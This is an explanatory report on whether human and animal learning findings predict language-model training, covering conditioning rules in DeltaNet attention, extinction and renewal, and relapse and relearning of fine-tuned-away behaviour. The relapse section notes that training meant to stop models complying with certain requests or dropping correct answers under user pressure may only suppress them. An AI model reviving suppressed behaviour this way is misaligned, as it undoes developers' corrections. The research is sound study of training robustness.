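# When Human Psychology Predicts How Language Models Learn

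## How an argument from human psychology to a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models. The people who build and study these models often have to guess how a model will respond to training before they have any results, and psychology is a common source of guesses. A patient who has lost a fear of dogs can regain it, so perhaps a behavior that training removed from a model can also return. People who try not to think of something tend to think of it, so perhaps a model told to avoid a word will produce it. Researchers have tested several of these guesses, and judging the results requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

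### How a model is made

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training changes and persist between conversations. A small model has several billion of them, and they usually start random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network goes through a very large body of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should give a high probability to "sugar".

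The error at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "sugar" came next and the model had given it a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.7; if the probability was 0.01, the error is about 4.6. Over a whole text, pretraining therefore adjusts the model to maximize the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out.

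A weight update is one small step toward that goal. For each weight w, the training program works out how the error L would change if w moved slightly, and then shifts w in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program updates all the weights at once, using a batch of many examples, and then moves on to the next batch. The text is kept only as slight changes to billions of weights, which the model also uses in its replies to everything else.

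Most companies publish little about the later stages. Apertus, a Swiss public project, is a useful example because it publishes nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller of the two current models, with 8 billion weights, was then trained on about 4 trillion more, with images and sound mixed in.

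Fine-tuning follows pretraining and adjusts the model on a narrower set of examples or by reward. When a developer fine-tunes on examples, the model still learns to predict the next token, but in sample conversations, and only the tokens of the reply count toward the error. Apertus used 3.7 million text examples, including worked mathematics, computer code and ordinary chat. This training also had a side effect. The sample conversations were fairly short, and after training on them, the 8-billion-weight model's score on a test of finding information in very long documents fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short documents held steady. The team had to add another round of training to fix this.

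When a developer fine-tunes by reward, the model writes its own answer instead of copying a sample reply, something scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. For Apertus, a program checked the mathematics against known solutions and ran the code against tests. The smaller model made about a million attempts, which produced only 480 updates. In a further stage, the model wrote twelve answers to each question, a second model judged them, and the update raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. People can also judge answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same order, pretraining and then fine-tuning toward the behavior of an assistant, and mentions paid workers who help by choosing between answers.

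### Weights and context

A model's reply also depends on its context, which is the text it is reading now, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. The context doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when a new conversation starts, whereas a change in the weights affects every later conversation with every user.

Models can learn a task through in-weight learning, which changes the weights in response to errors, or through in-context learning, which uses examples in the context and leaves the weights unchanged. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows how to tell the two apart in a very small model that learns pairs of tokens. The experimenters measure in-context learning using only rare tokens, so that the answer can come only from the pair shown in the context. To measure in-weight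 learning, they use common tokens and leave the correct pair out of the context, so that the answer has to come from the weights. The two are harder to separate in large models. For some tasks, giving the examples in the context random labels makes little difference, which *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) cites as a sign that part of what looks like in-context learning is recall from the weights.

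A language model can use the same facts quite differently depending on whether they are in its fine-tuning data or its context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Google model on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, with the name first, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When they gave the model a description and asked it to pick the name out of four, it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always preferred names that had come up as answers during training. The same model got nearly everything right when all the sentences were in its context. However, fine-tuning did let the model get from description to name in some cases when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, and it worked very well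 once the researchers added the model's own in-context inferences to the training data.

In-context learning is not always better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on artificial languages with fixed grammars. When the test strings came from the same language as the examples, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models. The advantage of in-context learning seems to be limited to using facts flexibly.

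Context and weight changes are also closely related mathematically. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that, for the kind of block that makes up language models, running the block with the context gives the same output as running it without the context but with slightly altered weights. So one can think of the context as a temporary weight change. A developer can make it permanent through training. In the last stage of training for the smaller Apertus model, a judge model wrote advice on how a reply could better follow the project's charter of values. The team computed how probable each token of that reply would have been with the advice in the context, then trained the model toward those probabilities without the advice.

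### From a human finding to a test

An argument from human psychology to a language model has four steps. It starts with a finding about people. A mapping then gives each term of the finding a counterpart in the model. The finding and the mapping together yield a prediction, and a test compares the prediction with what a model does.

People who hear a list of twenty words and then try to recall it do best on the first few and the last few. Suppose an engineer has written twenty rules for a customer-service assistant and wants to predict which ones it will break. She maps the list to the rules in the context, and recall to obeying them. She predicts that the assistant will break the middle rules most often, and tests this by shuffling the rules over a thousand conversations and counting violations by position. A colleague starts from the same finding but maps the list to the order in which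 fine-tuning presents the rules. He predicts that the model will retain the rules from the start and end of training. Her prediction concerns the context and his concerns the weights, so one could easily succeed and the other fail, and neither result would cast doubt on the finding about human memory.

Most of the difficulty is in the mapping, because human learning has no obvious counterpart in a model. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and models the same true-or-false statements about which of five famous Americans was better at chess. People took ten rounds on average to pass 90% accuracy, fine-tuned models took 35, and models with the statements in their context took two. In a later test on every pairing, including reversed ones that neither people nor models had practiced, people averaged 86% to 90%, while the fine-tuned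 models fell to chance on the reversed pairs. The models with the statements in context did better than that, but not as well as people, and were swayed more by what they already associated with the names.

In this task, people learned faster than models did by one method and slower than by the other, where the two methods were changing the weights and using the context, and they generalized better than models did with either. Of the 54 people who learned the statements well enough to stay in the analysis, 29 reported keeping an explicit ranking in mind while learning, whereas the models did not form one unless the researchers supplied it. The exact number of rounds is weak evidence because it depends on the learning rate and other settings the researchers chose, and because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The reversal failure is harder to attribute to settings, because Lampinen and colleagues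 also found it in a different model.

The argument also has to map measurements of people to measurements of the model. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, discuss research that runs in the other direction, from models to people, and call the assumption that ties a model's output to a human measurement a linking hypothesis. A common one ties the improbability a model assigns to a word to the time people take to read it. Shah and Varma warn that such links are often distant, which leaves it unclear whether a good match explains anything. An engineer who equates obeying a rule with remembering a word has made a similar link, and a fairly distant one.

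### Three reasons why a model might resemble people

Suppose the engineer's prediction comes true. Whether she should trust psychology for her next one depends on why the model resembled people this time. This report uses its own classification of three possible reasons, and more than one can apply to the same resemblance.

A model may resemble people because it imitates text that people wrote. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict human writing, including its mistakes. Writers tend to put important things first and last, so a model that predicts their text may come to rely more on what appears there, which would be enough to produce the engineer's result. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) traces biased decisions in models to the human behavior described in their training text, and suggests that the mimicry persists even where the text labels the behavior as a bias. Marks, Lindsey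 and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, go further and treat the assistant as a character that the model simulates, though they consider the training quite unlike human learning.

A model's imitation of human writing can support predictions about what it will write in situations that people have often written about, but gives little support to predictions about what training does to its weights. For example, a model can write a convincing story about a man who cannot forget a phone number, but we can't infer from this how hard it would be to train that number out of the model.

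Imitation of human text is only a limited guide, even to what a model writes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that human-like answers in the training text do not guarantee human-like answers to a new question, because models may generalize by similar wording, while people generalize by meaning. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that some biases are stronger in models than in the people they learned from. It also reports that models prefer text by other models to text by people, which they are unlikely to have learned from human writing.

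Fine-tuning weakens the resemblance as well. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability various models gave to each response. Models that had only been pretrained almost always predicted people's responses better than their fine-tuned versions did. The average gap is small, 0.11 standard deviations for models fine-tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models fine-tuned to reason, but in one model family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The assistants people use are fine-tuned, so an argument from imitation is weakest for the models that matter most in practice.

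A second possibility is that the model's learning rule is mathematically like one that psychologists have proposed for animals or people. The standard example is the Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, which describes how an animal comes to expect an outcome, such as food, after a signal, such as a bell. *PALMS* (2026), a paper on software for simulating such rules, describes learning under it as driven by the gap between the outcome and the combined prediction from all the signals present. In simplified form:

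ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of one signal's link to the outcome, ΣV is the total for all the signals present, λ is the outcome, and α and β set the speed of learning. With a single signal, an outcome of 1 and a combined speed of 0.3, the strength rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.657. The steps shrink as the outcome becomes less surprising. Engineers arrived at much the same formula, which they call the delta rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) derives it as a single weight update for a one-layer network with squared error. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) proves that one type of attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens in the context to one another, follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly.

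A shared rule can support exact predictions, even for a model that has never processed a sentence about people. But the predictions hold only where the equation does. A full language model has many layers and a different measure of error, and the attention layer in that proof updates a memory of the context while the weights stay fixed. Also, where the rule describes animals or people badly, a model that follows it will not resemble them.

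The third reason is that the task may impose the same limits on any learner. Trott describes experiments in which models early in training predict words by their overall frequency, then from the preceding word, then from longer and longer stretches of text. The pattern recurs in models of many sizes trained on different texts. It makes sense for any learner that starts with no knowledge, because guessing common words is the quickest way to reduce errors. A child who learned common words first would resemble the model in this respect, but the two might have nothing in common except the statistics of the language they learned from.

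Limits shared by people and models can support predictions about what a learner picks up early, what it finds hard, and what trade-offs it faces. They reveal little about mechanism, and the predictions fail where the limits are not shared. People learn language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), while models train on trillions. Their memory differs just as much. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that as models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read, and attributes this to the models' larger training data and stronger memory.

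An experimenter can sometimes tell the reasons apart by controlling what a model learns from. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls this controlled rearing, after experiments that manipulate what newborn chicks see. The engineer could train a small model on random strings in which no position matters more than another. If the model still lost track of the middle of a list, imitation of human writers could not be the cause, but she would not yet know whether the cause was a shared rule or a shared limit.

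### Four questions for every case

Philosophers and psychiatrists have standards of their own for arguments like these, which come up after the cases. Each case answers the same four questions:

1. How firm is the human finding? The answer covers whether other researchers have repeated it, and in whom.
2. Did anyone make the prediction in advance? An advance prediction is one that someone stated before the result was known, as opposed to an explanation found afterwards.
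3. Does a rival explanation predict the same result? A rival explanation is one that needs no analogy with people.
4. Did the researchers compare a control model, one that differed only in the ingredient that the analogy singles out?

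## Animal conditioning and the memory inside attention layers

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a signal predicts an outcome. For example, an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and then gives a rat a brief shock, until the rat freezes when it hears the tone alone. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for about a century, mostly in animals, and have designed many experiments to distinguish between theories of it. These experiments are now useful in research on language models because one type of attention layer follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule of conditioning exactly. Arguments from psychology should therefore be more likely to work here than elsewhere in the study of language models.

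### Blocking

The Rescorla–Wagner rule changes a signal's strength by a learning rate times the error, which is the outcome minus the total prediction from all the signals present. Suppose a rat already expects a shock whenever it hears a noise, and the experimenter starts turning on a light along with the noise. The total prediction is already correct, so the error is close to zero and the light gains almost no strength, even though a shock follows it every time. Psychologists call this blocking.

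Leon Kamin first reported blocking in rats that pressed a bar for food. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, describes the design. One group had 16 trials in which a noise was paired with a shock, then eight in which the noise and a light together were paired with a shock. A control group had only the last eight. Kamin then turned on the light alone and measured how much less the rats pressed, on a scale where 0 means they stopped completely and 0.5 means they carried on as usual. The control group scored about 0.05, which indicates strong fear. The group with the earlier noise training scored 0.45, so it had learned almost nothing about the light, although a shock had followed the light equally often in both groups.

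The rule also predicts how strong blocking should be. Take a learning rate α of 0.3 and an outcome of 1. Each pairing of noise and shock removes 30% of the remaining error, so after p pairings the error is (1 − α)^p. After eight it is 0.7⁸, or about 0.058, and the noise has a strength of 0.942. When the light joins in, the two signals share what is left of the error. In the control group they share the full error of 1. Everything the light gains is proportional to the error at the start of this stage, so it ends up with 0.058 times the strength it would have had in the control group (0.029 instead of 0.5 after eight trials). The proportion lost to blocking is therefore

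1 − (1 − α)^p = 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.942

and it does not depend on how many times the noise and light appear together.

Real animals do not always show blocking. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 failures to find it in rats and mice, with procedures very similar or identical to published ones. Critics have found problems with most of these experiments. Ten used two signals from the same sense, such as a tone and a clicker, so learning about one could carry over to the other. In three, the control animals showed almost no fear of the added signal, so there was little learning for blocking to reduce. But Maes and colleagues still found no blocking when they dropped those three, and in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* they called for experiments to establish when it occurs. Soto (2017), one of the critics, agrees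 that models of the Rescorla–Wagner generation cannot explain the failures and points to newer theories. Blocking is probably real, since researchers have found it in several species and with many kinds of response, but as Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note, it depends a good deal on the details of the procedure.

Researchers test people with less unpleasant outcomes. *Evidence of absence* describes a version in which participants play a hospital inspector and rate how dangerous foods are. They learn that food A causes food poisoning, and then that A and B together do. Blocking has occurred if they rate B as safer than a food that appeared only in a poisonous pair where both foods were new.

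### Extinction, and why it does not erase

If the experimenter keeps sounding the tone but stops giving shocks, the rat gradually stops freezing, which is called extinction. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats extinction as unlearning. The outcome is now 0, so the error is negative, and the tone's strength falls back toward zero until the original association is gone. Psychologists widely accept that this account is wrong, and *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) calls it the model's main weakness.

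Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four ways in which extinguished responses come back. In spontaneous recovery, which Pavlov discovered, the response returns after time has passed. In renewal, it returns when the surroundings change, especially when the animal goes back to where it first learned the response. If the animal had learned to fear a tone paired with shock, a few shocks without the tone can also bring the fear back. Pairing the tone with shock again often, though not always, restores the fear faster than the animal would learn to fear a new signal.

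Renewal is very persistent. In one experiment, rats lost their fear after about 20 trials without a shock. The experimenters continued to 84 trials, but the fear still returned in the original chamber. Other experiments have found renewal after more than 160 trials. Renewal also occurs with drug rewards. Rats that had learned to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine stopped when the lever no longer delivered the drugs. The rats that had stopped in a different chamber started pressing again when they returned to the first one, at about the same rate as when extinction began.

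Bouton proposes that extinction adds a second memory without erasing the first. The tone then has two meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and the surroundings determine which one the animal retrieves, just as "Fire!" means different things in a cinema and at a shooting range. The "no shock" memory seems to depend more on the surroundings than the "shock" memory does. Bouton also treats the passage of time as a change of surroundings, which makes spontaneous recovery a kind of renewal. Some experimental evidence supports this, since a cue that reminds the animal of extinction reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal.

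Bouton's account leaves open when an animal forms a new memory and when it changes the old one. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, develop the idea that animals infer hidden causes for what they experience. When shocks stop abruptly, the rat infers that a different, safe cause has taken over, and its beliefs about the dangerous one do not change. If so, reducing the shocks gradually should keep the rat from inferring a new cause and let it unlearn the original fear. In an earlier experiment by Gershman and others, rats heard 24 tones during extinction, and one group still received shocks on the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th. Fear returned less in this group than after ordinary extinction, and less than in rats that received the same number of shocks increasingly often. Later work found that gradual extinction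 also helps people. However, the original version of the theory could not reproduce the difference between shocks of decreasing and increasing frequency, so Song and colleagues had to add several assumptions.

Extinction may work differently in different cases. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction*, cite evidence that some extinction does weaken the original connections in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. But the return of extinguished responses is among the firmer findings this report draws on. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* lists cases of renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and punishments.

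### The same rule in an attention layer

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and returns a mixture of their values. Most language models use softmax attention, which keeps the key and value of every token in the context and gives the most weight to the closest matches.

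Linear attention is a cheaper alternative. Instead of keeping every token, the layer keeps a single table of numbers, S, whose size stays fixed however long the text is. A query q retrieves qS. The variants of linear attention differ mainly in how they add a new key k and value v to the table. Plain linear attention uses

S ← S + kᵀv

where kᵀv multiplies each number in the key by each number in the value, which gives a table the same size as S. A variant called DeltaNet uses

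S ← S + α kᵀ(v − kS)

In *Attention as Conditioning*, Mu Qiao of Meta shows that DeltaNet's update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule in different notation. The key encodes which signals are present, and the value is the outcome. The product kS is what the table returns for this key before the update. It sums the entries for every signal present, so it is the total prediction, and v − kS is the error. DeltaNet multiplies this error by a learning rate and adds the result to the entries of the signals that are present.

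A table with two entries shows this. Let the key (1, 0) stand for a noise and (0, 1) for a light, and let the outcome be 1. Eight noise trials at a learning rate of 0.3 change the table from (0, 0) to (0.942, 0). When the noise and light then occur together, the key is (1, 1) and the prediction is 0.942 + 0, so each entry gains 0.3 × 0.058, or about 0.017. The arithmetic and the amount of blocking, 0.942, are the same as for the rat.

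Plain linear attention has no error term. Each pairing adds 1 to the entry of every signal present, so after eight trials with both signals the light's entry is 8, whether or not the noise was trained first. Blocking is therefore zero. Psychologists call this learning by contiguity, or simple association, and they largely abandoned it as a full account of conditioning because of results like Kamin's.

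The rules also differ on extinction. A trial without an outcome has a value of 0, so plain linear attention leaves the table unchanged. DeltaNet removes 30% of the remaining response on each such trial, or 97% of the original after ten. If later keys do not overlap with the old one, nothing in a single table of this kind could bring the response back.

### Tests on trained models

Algebra is enough to work out what a bare update rule does, but a trained network also learns its own keys, values and learning rates, which could easily hide the effect. Qiao therefore trained small networks of one or two layers to read between 4 and 16 random pairs and recall the partner of a given item. The items were lists of numbers rather than words, and the training data included no conditioning experiments. Qiao then ran the experiments inside the context, with the weights fixed, so "training a cue" means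 showing it to the network a few times in one sequence.

The comparison is well controlled because the networks had the same size and training task but differed in how their attention layers stored what they read, which is the feature the analogy is about. The main predictions follow from the equations, so nobody could have fitted them to the results, although some follow-up tests came later.

To test for blocking, Qiao showed a network cue A with outcome U four times, then A and B together with U four times. A third cue, G, was paired with a different outcome, W. In the test, Qiao presented B and G together. A network that had learned little about B should answer mostly with W, while one that had learned about B should give a mixture of U and W. On a measure of blocking where zero means none, DeltaNet scored 0.259, plain linear attention 0.020 and softmax attention 0.006.

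These scores are not on the same scale as 0.942, but blocking was also well below the formula's prediction when Qiao measured it directly inside the layer. It was about 0.47, mainly because the trained network's key for two cues together was not the simple sum of their separate keys. The formula did, however, predict how blocking grows with practice. At the learning rate the networks had acquired, one early pairing should produce about 70% as much blocking as four, and two should produce 91%. The measured figures were 66% and 90%.

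DeltaNet also overwrote old associations, as the equation requires. Qiao paired a cue with one outcome five times, then with a different outcome five times. DeltaNet retained 0.065 of the original association, compared with 0.676 for softmax attention and 0.689 for plain linear attention. If a user corrects a fact late in a conversation, a DeltaNet-type layer would tend to replace the old version, while the other two would blend the old and new versions.

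Extinction went less well. After eight trials without an outcome, the trained one-layer DeltaNet had lost only 14% of its response, compared with 9% when unrelated pairs replaced those trials. Softmax attention lost 94%. This order is the opposite of what the bare update rules give, which is a loss of 97% for DeltaNet and 50% for softmax.

The apparent spontaneous recovery nearly disappeared once Qiao corrected two problems with the test. When Qiao first tested the cue again after extinction and some unrelated tokens, the response of a two-layer DeltaNet rose by about 8%. But the networks had trained only on sequences of up to 20 tokens, and the numbers that mark later positions were still at their random starting values, so a late test put the cue in a position the network had not learned to handle. The networks also tended to answer with whatever outcome was in the context, even for a cue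 they had never seen, and this tendency changed as more tokens went by. Qiao moved the tests to positions within the trained range and subtracted the response to a cue that had never appeared. Across 60 networks and 20 settings, the largest average rise was then 0.29%.

This is good evidence that the 8% was an artifact, but weaker evidence that DeltaNet never recovers. A response has to be extinguished before it can recover, and extinction reached 10% in only 6 of the 21 settings that Qiao tested formally. In a later test with stronger extinction and blank tokens for the delay, six DeltaNet networks did show a rise of about 12% over the control.

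Qiao tested renewal with the standard animal design. The network learned the cue alongside one context token, went through extinction alongside another, and was then tested on the cue with the first token again. In softmax attention, the response returned by 38.8% in one-layer networks and 43.8% in two-layer ones, beyond what the cue and the context token would produce separately. Of 21 networks with error-correcting rules such as DeltaNet's, 18 showed no renewal. The other three were among those where extinction had worked best, so here too the negative result is less secure than it seems from the count.

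Softmax attention keeps the first memory, as Bouton thinks animals do, but only because it keeps everything. The tokens from the first stage are still in the context, unchanged, and when the first context token reappears, the query matches them better than it matches the tokens from extinction. Animals don't keep a complete record like this. On Bouton's account, they learn something new during extinction, and that new learning is tied more closely to its surroundings than the old. The similarity is therefore not enough to conclude that softmax attention behaves more like a rat than DeltaNet does.

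Two tests could distinguish the two explanations. If time is a kind of context, as Bouton proposes, an animal that shows renewal should also show spontaneous recovery, and animals do. Softmax attention showed strong renewal but almost no recovery, even in networks where extinction was nearly complete. The second test would move the network to a third context after extinction. Animals often respond again there, because the original learning carries over to new places better than extinction does. Softmax attention stores both stages in the same way, so there is no obvious reason for it to favor the first.

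DeltaNet presents the reverse problem, because it matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule where the rule is wrong about animals. An extinguished association can return in rats, but the rule predicts that it will stay away, which is closer to what happened in DeltaNet. That prediction comes from the mathematics and requires no psychology. Qiao accepts that the results that follow from the update rules could equally come from treating attention as a way of reducing error step by step.

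Psychology did supply some useful experiments. Engineers had grouped DeltaNet with MesaNet, a design that finds the exact best fit to everything in the context, because both reduce the same error. An experiment called backward blocking, in which cues A and B are trained together and then A is trained alone, shows a difference between them. DeltaNet's rule leaves the strength of B's association with the outcome at 0.5, whereas MesaNet's lowers it to almost zero, since A is now enough to predict the outcome.

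Large models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, already use layers related to DeltaNet alongside other kinds of attention. Qwen3-Next uses a version with a gate that lets the whole table fade, which weakens blocking. If the table keeps 90% of its contents at each step, blocking falls from 0.71 after one trial with both cues to 0.16 after sixteen. Qiao's results may not hold in models of this size, where softmax layers could retrieve what the other layers have overwritten.

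### From the context to the weights

Everything so far concerns what a network picks up from its context. An older link, the delta rule, connects conditioning to the training of weights. Engineers had been using the rule for two decades, since 1960, before Sutton and Barto (1981) pointed out in *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks* that it resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The delta rule is gradient descent, the method that trains language models, applied to the simplest possible predictor.

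That predictor multiplies each signal xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If the outcome is λ, the squared error is

L = ½(λ − Σwⱼxⱼ)²

Changing wᵢ slightly changes the error at a rate of −(λ − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ. A step of gradient descent goes the other way, so with a learning rate η the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(λ − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ

When a signal is present, xᵢ is 1 and this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule; when it is absent, xᵢ is 0 and nothing changes. Dawson (2008) shows that the perceptron, a one-layer network formally equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model, can still make different predictions about some conditioning experiments because the two carry out their calculations differently.

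The identity no longer holds once there is a second layer. Suppose a signal x passes through a weight a and then a weight b, so that the prediction is abx. The update to a is now η × error × b × x, so the effective learning rate for a depends on b, which is also changing. If another signal also passes through b, then training on the first changes the response to the second, even though the second was absent. This cannot happen under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Attention as Conditioning* makes the same distinction for Titans, a design that updates its memory by gradient descent as it reads. Titans follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule when its memory has one layer and it uses no momentum or decay, but not when the memory has multiple layers. Qiao derives no predictions for the multilayer case.

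A language model has dozens of layers, so the 0.942 formula gives no exact result for its pretraining or fine-tuning. But one general feature still holds: the error measure used in pretraining pushes a token's output score in proportion to the outcome (1 if the token came next, 0 if not) minus the probability the model gave it. A model therefore learns little from text it already predicts well. This makes it reasonable to look for something like blocking in fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for an unwanted behavior to the training prompts, can be read as an example.

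The equations are much less helpful for predicting extinction. A one-layer predictor with separate signals would lose an extinguished response permanently, but in a deep network the weights that produced a behavior also serve many others, and further training may leave much of what produced it in place. Researchers therefore need to experiment on the weights themselves to find out whether a behavior that developers have trained away can return.

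## Relapse: trained-away behavior that comes back

Developers often train a model to stop doing something, such as complying with certain requests or abandoning a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. They also use unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private details about a person, without changing anything else. A relapse occurs when the old behavior or knowledge comes back. Since developers and their customers may fine-tune the same model several times, later training can cause an unintended relapse.

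### What psychology predicts

Psychology suggests four things about relapse, some much better supported than others. The best supported is that training hides a response without erasing it, as in Bouton's account of extinction. There is also good evidence for savings, an effect Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885, in which people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korean-born adults raised by adoptive families in Sweden or the Netherlands remembered no Korean, yet relearned its sound contrasts unusually fast. The Swedish group, however, did worse than other Swedes at judging Korean grammar.

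There is little evidence that more extinction makes a response slower to return. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the early trials without a shock remove nearly all of the response, so later ones make almost no difference. In rats, renewal can occur even after very long extinction.

The last prediction is that reminders related in meaning bring back a forgotten response, as the name of a street might bring back a neighbor's face. This is closer to common sense than to an established result. The closest finding in animals is that fear of a tone can return after a few shocks given without the tone.

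### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model loses a behavior and its internal basis at the same time. This is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody has a full list of the rules a model has learned, so they wrote an artificial grammar and trained small networks on it.

Each sentence in this grammar is 16 tokens long and is generated by a four-level tree that starts with one symbol. At each level, rules replace every symbol with a pair. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each with six possible replacement rules. Like synonyms, the six replacements for a symbol can be swapped without affecting the rest of the sentence.

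The researchers pretrained a network of 12.6 million weights for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the network on sentences that used only the other three. This is fairly close to extinction, because the network at first gives some probability to a continuation from a deleted rule, but that continuation never appears, and each update makes it less probable.

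Before fine-tuning, the deleted rules made up half of the rules in the network's own sentences. That share fell quickly to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the top. The researchers then took a sentence, swapped one of its rules for a deleted synonym, and compared the network's internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) of the two versions. These stayed almost identical after the network stopped writing with the deleted rules, and diverged only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could also still use a passage containing deleted rules to predict how the sentence would end.

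The two kinds of loss depend differently on the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each update so that every weight moves by about η, however large or small the gradient is. If all the steps go in the same direction, a weight moves a distance of ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, the steps mostly cancel, and the typical distance is only η√t. To cover a distance d, a weight therefore needs

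d/η steps if the movement is steady, or (d/η)² steps if it is random.

Suppose that d is 0.1:

| Learning rate | Steps, steady movement | Steps, random movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 333 | 111,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00003 | 3,333 | 11,100,000 |

The distance is invented, but the learning rates are the three used in the experiment. As in the table, the time to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time to lose their representations was proportional to 1/η². This suggests that fine-tuning suppresses the behavior steadily, while the representations are lost through random drift in the weights. A lower learning rate also widens the gap between the two times. In the table, random movement takes 333 times as long as steady movement at the highest rate and 3,333 times as long at the lowest, so fine-tuning at a lower rate would remove a behavior but leave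 more of its representations in place.

A further experiment supports the drift explanation. The researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once that probability was low enough. The deleted rules then settled at a small constant rate, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

Training first hid the behavior, as the analogy suggests, but with enough training it also erased what produced the behavior. Luo and colleagues explain both stages by the arithmetic of weight updates, without using psychology. They also ran a test that resembles renewal, giving the fine-tuned network the first half of a sentence written partly with deleted rules. This is a little like putting a rat back in the chamber where it learned its fear. The network continued the sentence almost entirely with the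 remaining rules, so a prediction of renewal would have failed here. Other researchers, however, have recovered suppressed abilities from larger models by changing the prompt.

The separation also appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues pretrained a network of 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the network had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. The result was similar when they kept French and dropped English, and when they replaced French with Turkish. They also fine-tuned two larger models to format computer code in a single style, but the separation appeared only in some cases. It is therefore still unclear how far the result extends to models of the size people use.

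### Savings in neural networks

If the basis of a behavior survives, the behavior should be quick to relearn. Luo and colleagues resumed training on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules again made up 45% of the network's output. At the upper three levels, a network that had suppressed the rules but kept their representations relearned them much faster than a new network learned them from random weights, and the advantage was largest at the top level.

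The lowest level was an exception. Relearning it was slower than learning it the first time, however short the fine-tuning had been. A new network learns this level within very few steps because it involves only neighboring tokens, whereas the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression. Once the representations were gone, relearning was slower for all of the lower three levels, and only the top level was still relearned faster than it was first learned. These figures come from a single run.

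A new network is also an imperfect comparison, since it lacks everything else the fine-tuned one has learned. The bilingual experiment had a better control, a network trained only on English. After 100 steps of English-only training, the bilingual network recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long as the control took to learn French for the first time.

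In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) took the idea of savings directly from memory research and specified the main comparison in advance. The experiment used 576 invented facts and a language model with 1.5 billion weights. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the right answer. A second copy saw the same names and answers equally often but never learned which went together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts, and 100 steps into this training, Zhou taught them all the original fact.

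The copies that had once known the right answer learned it faster in all three runs. Zhou estimates that this saved about 18% of the updates needed to learn a completely new fact. Copies that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. The main weakness is that forgetting was only partial, so the first group began relearning with a head start. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this statistically. A harsher procedure almost removed the head start but also broke the model.

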